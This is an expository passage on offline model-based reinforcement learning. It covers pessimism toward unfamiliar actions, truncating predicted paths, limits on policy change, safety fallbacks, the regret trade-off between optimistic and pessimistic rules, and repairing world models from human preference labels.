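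Newer methods use the same idea with different penalties. *Manifold-Constrained Energy-Based Transition Models for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) ends a predicted path when it enters an unreliable region and gives no further reward. This is equivalent to a HALT state with a reward of 0, which is pessimistic only if the alternative rewards are usually positive. If a robot receives a reward of −1 per step until it reaches its goal, ending the path early avoids further losses, so the planner may favor paths into unreliable regions.

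Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) cut off a prediction when the uncertainty of a single step exceeds one threshold or the uncertainty accumulated along the path exceeds another. The second threshold stops long predictions in which every step looks acceptable but the errors build up. With this method, a one-wheeled robot learned to race from 11 minutes of real driving and clearly outperformed a conventional predictive controller.

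Cutting off a prediction keeps unreliable data out of training, but does not by itself make the robot avoid the uncertain region. Frauenknecht and colleagues describe a learned safety filter that treats entering that region as a failure. It replaces each risky action with the closest one that avoids both failure and uncertainty over the long run. The filter reduced failures by two orders of magnitude compared with methods that only limit the average failure rate, though it does not strictly guarantee safety.

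### Staying close to the current policy

A planner can also limit how far each new policy departs from the one that collected the data. *Deep SPI* (Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke, 2025) illustrates the danger of larger departures with a model that wrongly predicts a reward of 20 in a region where all real rewards are negative. The current policy almost never visits that region, so the mistake barely affects the model's average error, but a planner that trusts the model would choose a policy that goes there.

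Their rule limits the ratio between the new and old probability of each action:

2 − C ≤ new probability / old probability ≤ C, with C between 1 and 2.

With C = 1.5, the probability of an action that the old policy takes 1% of the time can rise to at most 1.5% in one update. An action with probability 0 stays at 0. The agent collects new data after each update, so the model can improve before the next update.

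The main theorem guarantees that the real improvement is at least the predicted improvement minus a term ζ. This term depends on the model's average error under the old policy, so errors in regions that this policy rarely visits add little to it. The theorem requires C to be below 1/γ, which is about 1.01 for γ = 0.99. At that limit, raising an action's probability from 1% to 50% takes about 390 updates, compared with 10 at C = 1.5. ζ can also be large: it is about 30 for γ = 0.99, C = 1.005, episodes of 100 steps and a weighted model error of 0.001 per step.

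The practical algorithm discourages large policy changes instead of forbidding them. Across 57 Atari games, it scored higher overall than a standard method without a world model. However, the agent learned its policy from real play and used the world model only to improve its internal representation of the game, so this result does not show whether the algorithm protects against model exploitation. A simple variant that learned its policy from imagined play made progress in several games, but its median score was below those of the baselines.

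### A hard edge or a gradual one

Forbidding unfamiliar settings requires choosing a boundary, while a gradual radius requires choosing a slope. A moderate error in the slope can do much more harm than a moderate error in the boundary. In the earlier machine example, the data end at setting 4. From there to setting 10, the predicted cost keeps falling while the true cost rises from 6 to 12. A boundary at 4 gives a true cost of 6, and one placed too far out, at 5, gives 7. With a gradual radius, a slope of 1.5 keeps the planner at 4, but a slope of 0.5 lets it go to 10, where the true cost is 12.

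A hard boundary, however, rules out actions regardless of their predicted benefit. It forbids a setting of 4.1 even if the model predicts a saving of 5 units there, whereas a penalty with a slope of 1.5 would be only 0.15. This matters when a small step outside the data could bring a large gain and a mistake would do limited harm.

A hard boundary also ignores differences between the actions it permits. In the warehouse example, the main aisle has a radius of 0.09 after 1,000 trips, and the side aisle has a radius of 0.29 after 100. With a threshold of 0.3, a planner would treat both as known and choose the side aisle, because its nominal value is 8.6 and the main aisle's is 8.1. With the gradual radius, the planner would choose the main aisle. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 would also lead to the main aisle, but only by forbidding the side aisle altogether.

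Both approaches fail if the measure of familiarity rates a few unfamiliar actions as familiar, because the optimizer is then likely to choose one of them. A planner can combine the two by letting the radius grow only as far as the assumed rate of change is credible and forbidding actions beyond that point.

### When nothing familiar is good enough

If all the good actions are unfamiliar, both methods return a familiar, mediocre one. In the warehouse, the untried door may well lead straight to the packing station, but a cautious robot will keep using the main aisle. To measure how much the quality of the records matters, Kidambi and colleagues trained MOReL on equal numbers of recorded steps from a random policy and from a partly trained one.

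| Simulated robot | Return with random data | Return with data from a partly trained policy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hopper | 2,354 | 3,642 |
| HalfCheetah | 2,698 | 6,028 |
| Walker2d | 1,290 | 3,709 |
| Ant | 1,001 | 3,663 |

This loss can occur even without caution. Kidambi and colleagues also prove that in some problems, any method that learns only from the records must do substantially worse than the best policy, because the records miss part of what that policy does.

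If no familiar action is safe, a planner who forbids unfamiliar actions and also sets a safety limit may have no permitted action left, whereas one who only minimizes worst-case loss always gets an answer. This happened when Maragno and colleagues used their method to design chemotherapy for groups of patients in clinical trials. The drugs and doses had to lie within the hull of past treatments and keep the predicted side effects below set limits. The published percentages imply that the optimizer found a treatment for only 85 of the 96 test groups.

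For the other groups, Maragno and colleagues suggest examining what would happen with looser side-effect limits or a larger hull, and asking clinicians whether the changes are appropriate. A program that loosened the limits automatically would remove the protection just when it was needed.

An automated planner therefore needs a fallback, an action that other evidence has shown to be safe. A warehouse robot might stop and call a person, and a doctor might give the standard treatment. Stopping is not always safe, for example when a car is in the fast lane of a motorway. The fallback must also remain available throughout the plan, so the planner should avoid states where the fallback is no longer possible. MOReL's HALT state is not such a fallback, because it exists only in the model, and a real robot that enters an unknown state still has to choose an action.

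### The case against pessimism

Pessimism, in this literature, means judging each action by a lower estimate of its value. Xiao, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *On the Optimality of Batch Policy Optimization Algorithms*, question whether theory really favours it. They study a planner who must choose one of k actions from fixed records. Action i has an average recorded reward m_i over n_i trials, and the planner chooses the action with the highest

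m_i + a/√n_i.

The rule is pessimistic if a is negative and optimistic if a is positive, and it ignores uncertainty if a = 0. In each case, the radius is proportional to 1/√n_i. Regret is the gap between the true average reward of the best action and that of the chosen one.

Xiao and colleagues prove that all three rules have worst-case regret within a logarithmic factor of the best possible, as long as the magnitude of a is not too large. This is because the worst case involves the action with the fewest trials, which may be much better or much worse than the others. It is impossible to tell which from the records, so every rule can fail.

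Suppose the true average reward is between 0.55 and 0.65 for a familiar action and between 0.3 and 1 for an unfamiliar one. The pessimistic rule picks the familiar action, and its regret can be as high as 1 − 0.55 = 0.45. The optimistic rule picks the unfamiliar action, and its regret is at most 0.65 − 0.3 = 0.35, so pessimism is the worse choice here by maximum regret.

They also show that no rule is close to the best on every problem. If a rule does well on one problem, its regret on some other problem is arbitrarily many times that of a rule better suited to that other problem.

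One reply is that the conditions under which pessimism does well are met more often. Pessimism needs many trials of one good action, whereas optimism needs many trials of every action that is worse than some good one. If five of ten actions, chosen at random, have plentiful data, pessimism has the better regret bound with a probability of at least 99.6%. Real records are not random, but people usually repeat actions that seem to work, which also favours pessimism. Optimism does better if the people recorded mostly repeated bad actions.

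*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) supports this reply for sequential problems by proving that, in certain settings, a more conservative update finds approximately the best policy among those the data cover.

Xiao and colleagues offer a criterion that favours pessimism. It divides the regret by the difficulty of estimating the best action's value from the records. By this measure, pessimism is optimal up to a logarithmic factor, while the ratio for the other two rules can grow without limit. The logic is the same as for the earlier guarantee that depends only on the comparator's radius. But a large regret counts for less under this criterion whenever the best action has few trials, so someone who objects to missing such actions will not find it persuasive.

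Safety is a more direct reason to be pessimistic, because a missed gain and an actual loss of the same size count equally toward regret. In the example above, the pessimistic choice guarantees an average reward of at least 0.55, while the optimistic choice guarantees only 0.3. If a reward below 0.5 means that someone gets hurt, the planner has good reason to choose pessimistically despite the higher regret.

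### Exploration and its conflict with safety

The case for optimism is much stronger when the planner can keep learning. An optimistic planner judges each action by the upper end of its range, so it tries the unfamiliar ones. Each trial narrows the range, and if the action is bad, the planner soon stops choosing it. A pessimistic planner that avoids a good action gets no new data about it, so it may never correct the mistake.

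Suppose the unfamiliar action has an average reward of 0.7 over 10 trials, with a radius of 0.4. If the average stays at 0.7, another 62 trials reduce the radius to about 0.149 and raise the lower estimate to 0.551, just above the familiar action's 0.55. A pessimistic planner then prefers the unfamiliar action.

When trials can cause harm, optimistic and pessimistic planners respond to the same uncertainty in opposite ways. Suppose a robot has taken a shortcut 100 times without harm, and the probability of harm must not exceed 1% per trip. With 95% confidence, that probability is between 0% and about 3%. The optimistic planner uses 0% and takes the shortcut, while the pessimistic planner uses 3% and refuses.

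By the earlier calculation, the robot needs 299 trips without harm to show that the shortcut meets the limit, so it needs 199 more. If the true probability of harm is 3% per trip, those 199 trips would cause about six harmful events on average, with a 99.8% chance of at least one. The limit therefore forbids the trials that could show the shortcut is acceptable.

A planner can sometimes escape this by making the trials less dangerous, such as by driving slowly, testing in an empty building or having a person ready to intervene. The results apply to normal use only if the difference in conditions doesn't matter. The planner can also expand the familiar region in small steps. In the safety filter that Frauenknecht and colleagues describe, data from permitted actions improve the model, and the filter becomes less restrictive as the region where the model is certain grows. This helps only if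 the permitted actions provide information about what lies beyond them.

### Repairing the model from human judgement

In *RENEW*, Bhamidipaty and colleagues try to improve the model without new trials. People often can't demonstrate the right action but can see that a predicted outcome is impossible, such as a robot passing through a wall. The researchers therefore ask a labeller which of two imagined transitions is more realistic, rather than which is better for the task, because a labeller judging the task might prefer the shortcut through the wall.

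The method works in rounds:

1. Measure how much an ensemble of models disagrees about each state and action.
2. Choose starting states with a probability proportional to that disagreement, and generate possible next states.
3. Ask which next state is the most plausible.
4. Retrain the model to give the preferred outcomes a higher probability, then repeat.

When the model assigns probabilities p and q to two single steps, training uses p / (p + q) as the chance that the labeller prefers the first. If the model assigns 0.2 to stopping at the wall and 0.8 to passing through it, the chance that the labeller prefers stopping is 20%. Training on a label that favours stopping therefore raises the probability of stopping and lowers the probability of passing through.

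The table shows the percentage of transitions that the models predicted correctly in mazes of different sizes, after training on 1,600 labels.

| Model | 5 × 5 | 10 × 10 | 15 × 15 | 20 × 20 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Before repair | 83.8% | 87.6% | 87.8% | 87.9% |
| Labels from random places | 89.7% | 93.2% | 92.3% | 93.2% |
| Labels from uncertain places | 96.5% | 97.2% | 94.4% | 94.9% |

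Choosing where to collect labels also preserved the model's existing accuracy. On Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, 100,000 labels from random places raised the prediction error from 0.038 to 0.043, while labels from places where the model was uncertain reduced it to 0.026.

Preferences carry much less information than real transitions. Training a model from scratch took about a million preference labels to match 1,000 recorded transitions. The labels also came from a program that knew the true outcomes, so the experiments do not show how well the method works with labels from people, who make mistakes. Bhamidipaty and colleagues measured prediction errors and uncertainty, and left the connection to practical planning methods for future work.

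The method can add only what the labeller knows. Most people can tell that a wall is solid, but few can say how much demand will fall at a price a shop has never charged. If labellers share a wrong belief, the models' predictions may converge on it, and a radius based on how much those predictions differ would then shrink around the wrong prediction.
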